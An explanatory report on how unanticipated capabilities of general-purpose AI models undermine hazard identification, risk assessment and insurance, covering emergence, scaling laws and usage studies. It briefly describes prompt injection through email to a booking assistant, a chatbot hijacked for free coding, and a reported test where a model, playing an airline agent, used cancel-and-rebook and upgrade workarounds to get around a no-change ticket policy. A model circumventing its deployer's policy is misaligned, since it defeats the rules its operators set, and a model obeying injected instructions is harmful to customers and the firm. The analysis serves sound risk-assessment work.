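# Unanticipated capabilities of generative AI and their effect on hazard identification, risk assessment and insurance

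## What is an unanticipated capability, and where does it enter a risk assessment?

A general-purpose model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and people use for many tasks, most of which nobody specified in advance. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A capability is anything a model can do under some prompt, with some tool or in some setting, even if nobody has tried it yet. An unanticipated capability is one that the developer did not train for, did not predict, or did not know of when it released the model.

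Unanticipated capabilities make a model's risks harder to judge for the developer, the deployer that builds the model into a product or workflow, and the insurer, because all of them start from a description of what the system does. For a car's braking system, that description is short and comes from the engineers who designed it, but nobody has a full description of what a general-purpose model can do.

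### The steps of a risk assessment

Standards for managing risk differ in detail but agree on the order of the steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe enough to operate, describes much the same process in safety engineering and defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. For example, a live cable is a hazard that can cause harm by electric shock.

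An imaginary travel firm can show how the steps connect. The firm deploys a general-purpose model as a booking assistant on its website and gives it access to a company email account, the payment system, and a code tool in which the model can write and run small programs.

The firm first describes the system by listing its intended functions: searching for flights and hotels, quoting fares, making and changing bookings, charging cards and paying refunds, emailing confirmations, and answering questions about baggage. The code tool is meant to convert currencies and sort fares.

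Next the firm identifies hazards by going through that list of functions and asking what could go wrong with each. The assistant might charge a card twice, book the wrong date, or email an itinerary to a stranger. For each hazard, the firm then identifies the exposures, which are the people, property and activities the hazard can reach, here the customer's bank balance, holiday and personal data. The firm can judge likelihood and severity only after these two steps, because both depend on which hazard meets which exposure. A double charge might happen once in ten thousand bookings and cost a few hundred dollars to put right. Finally, the firm compares the total risk with what it is willing to tolerate, and launches the assistant, restricts it, adds a safeguard or drops the idea.

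Each step uses only what the previous step produced. Suppose the first list omits the assistant's ability to write programs unrelated to travel. Then the hazards won't include such programs, the exposures won't include the computers they could reach, nobody will estimate a likelihood, and the firm will base its decision on a total that is too low. This omission is worse than a bad estimate because reviewers have no figure to challenge.

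The final decision also depends on the list. Older industries define acceptable risk by an event and a rate. Ziosi and colleagues cite the rule in US aviation that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance, for instance at hacking, that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. Developers have no such threshold for a capability that nobody has listed.

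Safety engineers partly address missed hazards by repeating the assessment throughout a system's life, so they can add a hazard they missed at the start. They still have to find out about it, and if the product sells quickly, they may do so only after it has caused harm.

### What the travel firm's list leaves out

The firm wrote a list of purposes. It bought the model for those purposes, but the model arrived with everything else it can do.

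An assistant that can email confirmations can also send a persuasive letter to any address under the firm's name. If it reads incoming mail, that text becomes part of its prompt, so a stranger can give the model instructions by writing to the firm. The payment system lets the assistant combine charges, refunds and cancellations in sequences that no clerk has tried. The code tool can run a currency conversion, but also a program that probes other companies' servers, if the firm has left it a connection to them. The assistant can also combine these tools. A program that reads the inbox, picks out customers with delayed flights and pays each of them a refund could be a useful service or a costly fraud, and it falls under no single heading on the list. More parties are exposed too, including hotels, airlines, card issuers and people who have never booked a trip with the firm.

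According to Ziosi and colleagues, the standards ask assessors to consider reasonably foreseeable unintended uses and misuse as well as intended purposes, but most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Even a diligent firm's list would soon be out of date, since new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system can do (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). If the firm later connects the assistant to a calendar, for example, the old assessment no longer describes the system in use.

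### Four meanings of "unanticipated"

People call a capability unanticipated in at least four situations. It helps to distinguish them because each surprises a different person at a different time.

Sometimes "unanticipated" means that the developer did not train for the capability. Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models did. Anthropic did not train it for that purpose, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme that gave selected firms early access to the model. The skill came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Anthropic gives the same explanation, that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find its weak points. Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises from the UK's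 AI Security Institute, a government testing body. No model could solve them a year earlier.

A task that a model was "not trained for" can be absent from the training objective and still closely resemble material in the training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point against loose talk of "new" abilities. The developer may also know about the capability at release. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do and limited access to it for a time, so a risk assessor could put the capability on the list even though nobody had set out to create it.

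In other cases the surprise comes earlier, when the developer trains a larger model and finds an ability that the smaller ones gave no reason to expect. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a well-known example, the addition of three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Somebody who had seen only the two smaller models would hardly have predicted the third result, although researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from the way they score the test. The paper also notes that researchers use "emergent" both for sudden jumps with size and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. These don't always occur together. A developer may see an untrained skill improve steadily from one model to the next,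 and may fail to predict when a skill it is deliberately training will appear.

A capability can also be present at release but unknown because nobody has yet elicited it. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about one test configuration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, shows how much elicitation can change a score. In a test of reading figures from biology papers, the model scored 54.9% without tools or extended reasoning, and 69.2% with extended reasoning and a simple tool for cropping images. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, went from 52.3% to 63.7% with the same help. An assessor who compared Opus 4.5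 without this help to Sonnet 4.5 with it would have ranked the older model higher, although the newer one scored better under both conditions.

Anthropic ran both versions of that test itself, so it found the extra ability. A developer that stopped after the first run would have missed it. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

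In the remaining situation, the system has no new ability, but people use it in a way the deployer did not foresee. Customers of the restaurant chain Chipotle place orders through a chatbot called Pepper. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers noticed in March 2026 that Pepper would also answer programming questions and write Python code. One of them worked out how the chat function communicated with Chipotle's servers, and another connected it to a coding program, so that anyone could program at the restaurant's expense. Chipotle soon closed the route. It was already common knowledge that chatbots could write code, but it was unexpected that people would use a restaurant's ordering chatbot for this, and a list of Pepper's functions like the travel firm's would not have included it.

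These situations overlap, and a single capability can pass through several of them. In practice, when the assessor lists the hazards, she needs to ask only whether she knows of the capability and has thought of this use of it. The developer's intentions during training do not settle either point.

### Capability and propensity

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls what a model can do its capabilities and what it tends to do its propensities, and concludes that current methods measure neither reliably. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the report with expert advisers.

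When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, it explicitly directed the model to attack vulnerable networks and gave it the access to do so. The model carried out multi-stage attacks, which shows that it has the capability. The test was not designed to measure how often the model would attack a network without such an instruction.

A test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 resembles the travel firm's situation. The model played a customer-service agent for a simulated airline whose policy forbade changes to the cheapest tickets. Testers expected it to refuse such requests. Instead, it sometimes cancelled the reservation and booked a new one for the date the customer wanted, or upgraded the customer to a cabin that allowed changes and then changed the flight. Each step followed the rules, but together the steps achieved the change the policy was meant to prevent. No one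 had instructed the model to look for such workarounds, and the behaviour persisted across several versions during development. It stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the aim was to block every path to a change. The model could presumably still find the workarounds, so the new wording changed its propensity to use them rather than its capability.

The travel firm needs to know the model's capabilities to identify hazards, and its propensities to estimate likelihood, above all for harm that occurs when no customer is trying to cause any. Ziosi and colleagues add affordances, meaning what the surrounding set-up lets the model do. Here these include the email account, the payment system and the code tool, all of which the firm chose. They read many developers' safety frameworks as giving affordances less systematic attention than capabilities and propensities, so a deployer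 cannot count on the developer to have assessed them.

### Three degrees of ignorance

Economists distinguish between not knowing that a hazard exists and not being able to put a number on a known hazard. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies their terms for this distinction to AI.

In the mildest case, the assessor knows what can happen and has the data to estimate how often. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and trials can show how frequently the drug causes it. The travel firm is in the same position with wrong dates, because after a few months it can divide the number of complaints by the number of bookings.

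The economist Frank Knight described a harder case in 1921, where people can list events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Once the firm has thought of the stranger who hides instructions in an email, it can list that event and even estimate the loss from a fraudulent refund. But it has no record to show how often this will happen to its own assistant, with its own tools.

John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations where people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. Analysts assign probabilities over an event space, the set of things that might happen, but under radical uncertainty that set is incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues say this is the central difficulty with the most advanced AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning as a result.

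If there are *n* possible harmful events, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and losses *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the firm's expected loss is the sum *p*₁*L*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ. With wrong dates, the firm can fill in both the probabilities and the losses. In Knight's case, it does not know the probabilities. Under radical uncertainty, it does not know *n*. Any event missing from its list can only add to the expected loss, so even with perfect figures for the listed events, their sum is only a lower bound.

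Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Hazard identification moves events out of the third group. It does not supply their probabilities, so it usually turns radical uncertainty into Knightian uncertainty. This is still useful, because a firm can limit spending on refunds without knowing how often anyone will try to steal one.

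The boundary also depends on what the assessor knows. Before March 2026, a restaurant chain might never have imagined that strangers would use its ordering chatbot to write software, but a language model developer could easily have predicted it. Even a complete list of capabilities would not identify every harmful event, because an event also requires a person with a reason to use the capability and a setting in which that use does damage. The developer has good knowledge only of the capability.

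## Why can developers not predict everything a model will be able to do?

Developers do not know everything their models can do, for two main reasons. Before training, they can forecast how well a model will predict text on average, but that average does not show which skills the model will have. After training, people keep finding prompts, tools and training methods that bring out capabilities that the first tests did not.

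### A predictable average

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model goes through a vast body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Developers measure the model's prediction error as the loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, 0.7 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens.

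As developers use larger models and more data, this average falls along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. They often write it as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict every word of a text. Developers estimate the constants from small, cheap models and then calculate the loss of a large one before they pay for it.

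Fitting the curve takes more care than one might expect from the formula. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it against one with 268 million. They also varied the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. They could not fit a usable curve with only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

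*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) observes that these laws let companies invest in a larger model with some confidence, because they know it will be better overall, but that nobody can say in advance exactly what it will be able to do. The paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

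A model can learn a new skill with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and that a model learns to add, so the probability it assigns to those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all tokens drops by only 0.000045, which no developer would notice. Some researchers suspect that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps like this one.

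A model's loss still gives some indication of its skills. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. A developer could use this to judge that two models are about equally capable, but not to predict what a model can do at a loss that no model has reached before, because someone first has to train and test such a model.

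### Skills that seemed to come from nowhere

The paper by Ganguli and colleagues gives three examples of such jumps. The one described earlier, from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition, comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The second comes from DeepMind's Gopher, which was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In the third, Google's models wrote programs to solve assigned problems. Their success rate hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

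Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Typically, as model size increases, the score stays near chance over several sizes and then climbs steeply.

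One of their cases shows how such a curve can mislead experts. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example first. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general kind as GPT-3 but with 540 billion parameters, scored clearly above chance, so the design had not been the limit.

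Wei and colleagues also warn that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can produce the same ability in a smaller model. A developer therefore can't rely on a table of abilities and the sizes at which they appeared to predict what the next model will be able to do.

### The scoring-rule objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a task needs a ten-token answer and the test gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

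| Chance that each token is right | Correct tokens out of ten, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors in real models are not independent, but the simple formula gives curves much like the published ones.

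"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how models are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the scoring counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. The paper also used larger test sets. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. With more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

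They then examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one requiring an exact answer and the other used for multiple-choice questions. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. Larger networks reconstructed pictures with steadily less error. But when the researchers counted a picture as reconstructed only if the error was below a chosen cut-off, an "emergent" ability appeared.

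So some of the famous jumps are not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But the last column of the table usually matters most to a risk assessor, because users need whole answers. A booking reference with nine correct characters out of ten is useless to a traveller, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The same is true of harm, since a model that gets one step of a fraud wrong may cause no loss, while a slightly better model completes the fraud.

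The objection does give developers a way to predict such a change. A developer who scores small models token by token can follow the middle column and calculate when whole answers will start to be correct. But she can do this only for a skill she already has a test for, so the method helps her predict when a known hazard will appear but doesn't help her identify hazards missing from the list.

### Why better scoring is not enough

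Researchers have also found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on copies of models saved at different points in training. The researchers scored the models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by accuracy, by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Under all three measures, performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

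Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure that divides the range of results by the median step from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last result a surprise, but the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the measure comes to 8.5, which is below the threshold for a possible emergent ability.

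A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that, to predict a model's score, a developer has to predict the probabilities it will give to the wrong options as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem step by step. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong option 2%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 7%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option twice the probability.

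The team measured how much this matters on five families of models and twelve tests. On a set of school science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer closely followed training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared it with the probabilities of the wrong options, that share fell to about 40%. The Brier score, which had smoothed out some of the earlier jumps, did not restore the close relationship with compute.

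*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped. The pattern also depended on details of the set-up. Results on a test of everyday knowledge followed a clean line in one research group's experiments but were irregular in another's, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. The 39% figure reflects current practice on one collection of tasks, and better methods may well raise it, but a developer can't assume that a new skill will be predictable.

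### The same training can give different skills

The graphs in this debate usually show one model at each size, because training a large model several times is too expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers, the usual design for language models, at each size. The models were trained to add long numbers. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a model needed a method that worked beyond the lengths it had seen. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which fixes a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples.

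At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that solved most of the long problems and one that solved hardly any. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. But a researcher who trained only one model per size could have seen a sudden jump if her model failed at one size and succeeded at the next. With other random seeds, she would have seen a steady rise. The two groups remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring rule alone did not create them.

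No model with fewer than three layers did the long additions well, but at three layers some runs suddenly did. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. If this holds more generally, a model can be large enough to learn a skill well before it is large enough to learn it in a typical training run.

To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They replaced part of its upper layers with random values and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required form. With 10%, some copies still failed in this way, while the rest scored at chance or better. Above 20%, all copies reached roughly chance or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters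 did so consistently at 10%.

Much of what these copies gained or lost was a modest skill, the habit of answering multiple-choice questions properly. Even so, their skills would have been hard to infer from training loss, because their losses formed a single smooth cluster while their exam results split into separate groups.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the models. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved throughout training. They compared five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million solved it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In each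 successful run, the probability of the correct answer stayed tiny for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. Attention had been spread almost evenly over the text, but after the leap some attention heads (the units that compute attention) showed useful patterns, such as linking each number to the one before it. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model that could do the task into the last one that couldn't. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the leap.

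If a sudden skill depends on an internal structure, developers might be able to watch for that structure. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried this with induction, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. For example, after a story has introduced Anna Meyer, the model should predict "Meyer" when "Anna" comes up again. Models first develop a simpler attention pattern that links each token to the previous one. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds and used the appearance of this pattern to predict when induction would follow.

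The median warning came 975 training steps before the skill appeared, or about 15% of training. A rule that used the loss gave 50 steps of warning, so it detected the skill at about the time it appeared. Howe set the prediction interval using half of the models, and it was right for all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule before applying it to new runs. It was right in all 10 cases with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

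The rule failed in a test that he had designed to break it. The test used a language in which the simpler pattern was useful for its own sake, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten models that he had prevented from learning induction. Adding a second signal, based on the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms.

These experiments differ greatly from the development of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. GPT-3 had more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model studied by Baherwani and colleagues, who leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and harder skills. Howe says he has not established that his method works on frontier models. It requires a named skill with a known forerunner, and researchers know of no forerunner for most of the skills that worry them. It also requires many comparable training runs, including some in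 which the skill cannot develop, while a frontier developer has only one run.

In both the Qwen and the Pythia experiments, larger models gained a given skill more reliably. Chance may therefore matter little for simple skills in a frontier model. It could matter more for skills at the edge of what the model can learn, which are also those risk assessors know least about.

### Surprises after training

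People can find ways to get more out of a finished model without changing its parameters. In the previous section's example, extended reasoning and a simple image-cropping tool raised a model's score by more than 14 points. Such gains are hard to forecast, partly because some techniques work only on large models.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, this helped with mathematical word problems only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. In smaller models it was no better than an ordinary prompt, so a developer who tried it on a small test model would have dropped it. Training models to follow written instructions reduced the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but helped at around 100 billion. Another group soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of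 a different design, so this threshold depended on the method.

New techniques also apply to old models. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022, other researchers reported that the largest models in the family reasoned better when users asked them to reason step by step, without giving any examples. Even a thorough assessment from 2020 could not have included this finding.

More computation can have a similar effect, because a user can let a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With a success rate of 2%, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily recognise a success, for instance when a program runs or a password opens an account. A tester who allows one attempt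 per question would therefore miss what the model can do for a user with the time and money for many attempts.

Further training changes the model itself. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that training models specifically on a task can produce the ability in smaller models than would otherwise have it. The smaller models apparently had the capacity but had seen too few examples. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on a small set of chosen data, can supply those examples, and the original developer may never learn of it.

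Often, though, a capability goes unnoticed only because nobody has given the model the right input. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that suitable inputs could make it discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game. Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models as recommendation systems, a use that few people had studied, and found that larger models performed better, with almost no training for the task. They conclude that whole areas of competence can remain unknown until somebody happens to provide an input that elicits them.

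Krakauer and colleagues report the view that many supposedly emergent abilities come from larger models' better use of examples in the prompt, and from later training in following instructions. This view would connect the two sources of surprise. If it is right, developers may be able to predict how these general abilities will grow, but they still have to work out what people will do with them.

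### Claude Mythos Preview

The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview is the most prominent recent case. Anthropic attributes it to general progress, not to training for hacking. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic does not publish its training data. Even if Anthropic is right, hacking is close to the skills it did train, because hacking partly involves working with software.

General progress may have such an abrupt effect because a long task can fail if any one of its steps fails. Suppose a task has 50 steps and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 61%. A developer who sees only a small improvement in general reliability could easily miss its effect on long tasks. Nobody has shown that this happened with Mythos Preview, but real attacks on software do need many steps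 to work together.

Anthropic responded by restricting the model's release. Through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme, selected organisations could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had models of similar ability.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, examined the public evidence on how large Mythos' jump in cyber skill was. It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier models. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

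"Seven months ahead of trend" implies that there was a trend, so anyone who had followed earlier models' results in hacking tests could have listed this hazard before April 2026, though with too late a date. That error is much less serious than missing the hazard entirely, but a software company that had planned its repairs around the trend would still have lost seven months of preparation. An insurer that had sold the company a one-year policy would have carried the extra risk for more than half the term without charging for it.

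## Why is it hard to list a model's benefits and who is exposed to it?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh its benefits against the harm it may do. An assessor will underestimate the harm if she misses hazards and the benefits if she misses uses. If *B*₁ and *H*₁ are the benefits and harms on her list, and *B*₂ and *H*₂ are those missing from it, her estimate of the net benefit is *B*₁ − *H*₁, which is wrong by *B*₂ − *H*₂. The error can go in either direction, so she can't correct for it just by being more cautious.

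Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may lock in measures that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people unprotected. Restricting a model also takes away benefits, because people already use such models in healthcare, research and education. A developer can compromise by releasing the model to a few organisations first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, but it has to choose those organisations for a use it already knows about.

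### What people use chatbots for

Developers learn about many uses from their customers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 OpenAI's chatbot had 700 million weekly users, who sent it 18 billion messages a week. Among people who had signed up in the same quarter, the number of messages per person rose over time. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute this rise to improvements in the models and to users slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do.

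To find out what the messages were about, the team took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, so no researcher had to read them, and the team grouped the categories into seven topics. The shares of the five largest topics changed a good deal within a year.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share a year later |
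|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

An assessor who relied on the 2024 figures would have identified the right topics but misjudged each one's share of use. Private use also grew faster than use at work, rising from 53% of messages in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025.

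Anthropic (2026) publishes a similar study of its Claude models, the Economic Index. For the June edition, the company sampled conversations every day and used a classifier to label the main output of each one as one of more than 30 types. Explanations were the main output in 17% of conversations, documents and reports in 15%, and guidance in 11%. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

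Each study describes the customers of one company. Programming accounted for 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages, but an earlier Anthropic study cited by Chatterji and colleagues found that it accounted for 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The two figures measure slightly different things, but much of the gap probably comes from the different customers. A developer therefore can't copy another company's list of uses, even if their models have similar abilities.

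### What the categories cannot show

The categories record what users asked for or received, but not how they used it. A letter to a landlord and a letter that defrauds a pensioner can both count as personal writing. Anthropic acknowledges that the type of output does not reveal its purpose, and also sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework. Plans and strategies were 44% work and 49% personal. This breakdown is useful to an economist, but a plan for fraud could be classed as either work or personal use.

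A sample of messages may miss rare uses entirely. If one ChatGPT message in a million serves some unusual purpose, a random sample of 1.1 million messages has about a one in three chance of containing none of them. Yet people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so this use would occur about 2,600 times a day. Even if the sample contained such a message, the classifier would assign it to the nearest existing category.

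The ChatGPT study also left out business customers, people who weren't logged in, users who gave their age as under 18 and those who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. It excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts too. Privacy is a good reason for most of these exclusions, but people who use a chatbot for fraud are more likely than other users to delete their conversations or be banned, so the study is a better guide to benefits than to misuse.

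Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of its data.

Economists can estimate the value of a model's benefits without listing them, because users can judge what a chatbot is worth to them without naming everything they do with it. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, based on choice experiments, that generative AI gave US consumers at least $97 billion in benefits in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The same method would not work well for harm, because many of the people a model can hurt don't know they are exposed to it.

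### Three thousand combinations

A deployer knows its own product, so it might hope to write a better list than the developer's. Suppose the travel firm identifies 20 capabilities of its booking assistant, 15 settings in which people use it (such as at home or at an airport during a strike) and 10 groups of users (such as families, travel agents and thieves). That gives 20 × 15 × 10 = 3,000 combinations. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Each capability discovered later would add 15 × 10 = 150 combinations and 25 hours of work.

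This count treats every capability separately, but the assistant can also combine them. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs, which gives 28,500 combinations of pair, setting and user group. Reviewing them would take more than two years. A newly found capability forms 20 new pairs and adds 3,000 combinations, as many as the entire first list.

Most combinations are harmless or make no sense, and a sensible reviewer would group similar ones, but she has to know which similarities matter. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the US, giving each person one short scenario about an imaginary chatbot. In one scenario, the chatbot wrongly tells someone preparing a quiz that no African country begins with K. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. The researchers class both as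 failures of common sense, but participants mostly associated the first with wasted time and false beliefs, and the second with physical injury. A reviewer who grouped the two as "gets simple facts wrong" would miss the risk of injury.

Li and colleagues argue that, as people find more uses for generative AI, it may become impractical to measure awareness of every possible risk. They instead organised their 24 scenarios around 12 failure modes, which are recurring ways an AI system causes harm, such as made-up facts, poor training data or malicious use. Such a list stays short and can be used in many settings. However, one of the 12 is "unanticipated use", where the developer fails to foresee a plausible use of the system. A reviewer can learn from this category that her list has gaps, but not what is missing.

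Half of the survey participants saw only a description of the use and had to say what might go wrong. Poor output came up in 27.8% of the answers and made-up facts in 26.7%, but few mentioned unanticipated or malicious use. The survey may understate how often people think of these uses, because most scenarios asked people to imagine themselves as the user, and few people picture themselves as the source of harm. The sample was also unusual in that 93% had used generative AI.

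The specialists who checked the scenarios also had trouble deciding what counts as an unanticipated use. In one example, a college instructor uploads students' essays and asks the chatbot whether AI wrote them. One of the eight specialists wondered when a use of a general-purpose chatbot could be called unanticipated, since nobody had said what the chatbot was for.

### People who never chose the system

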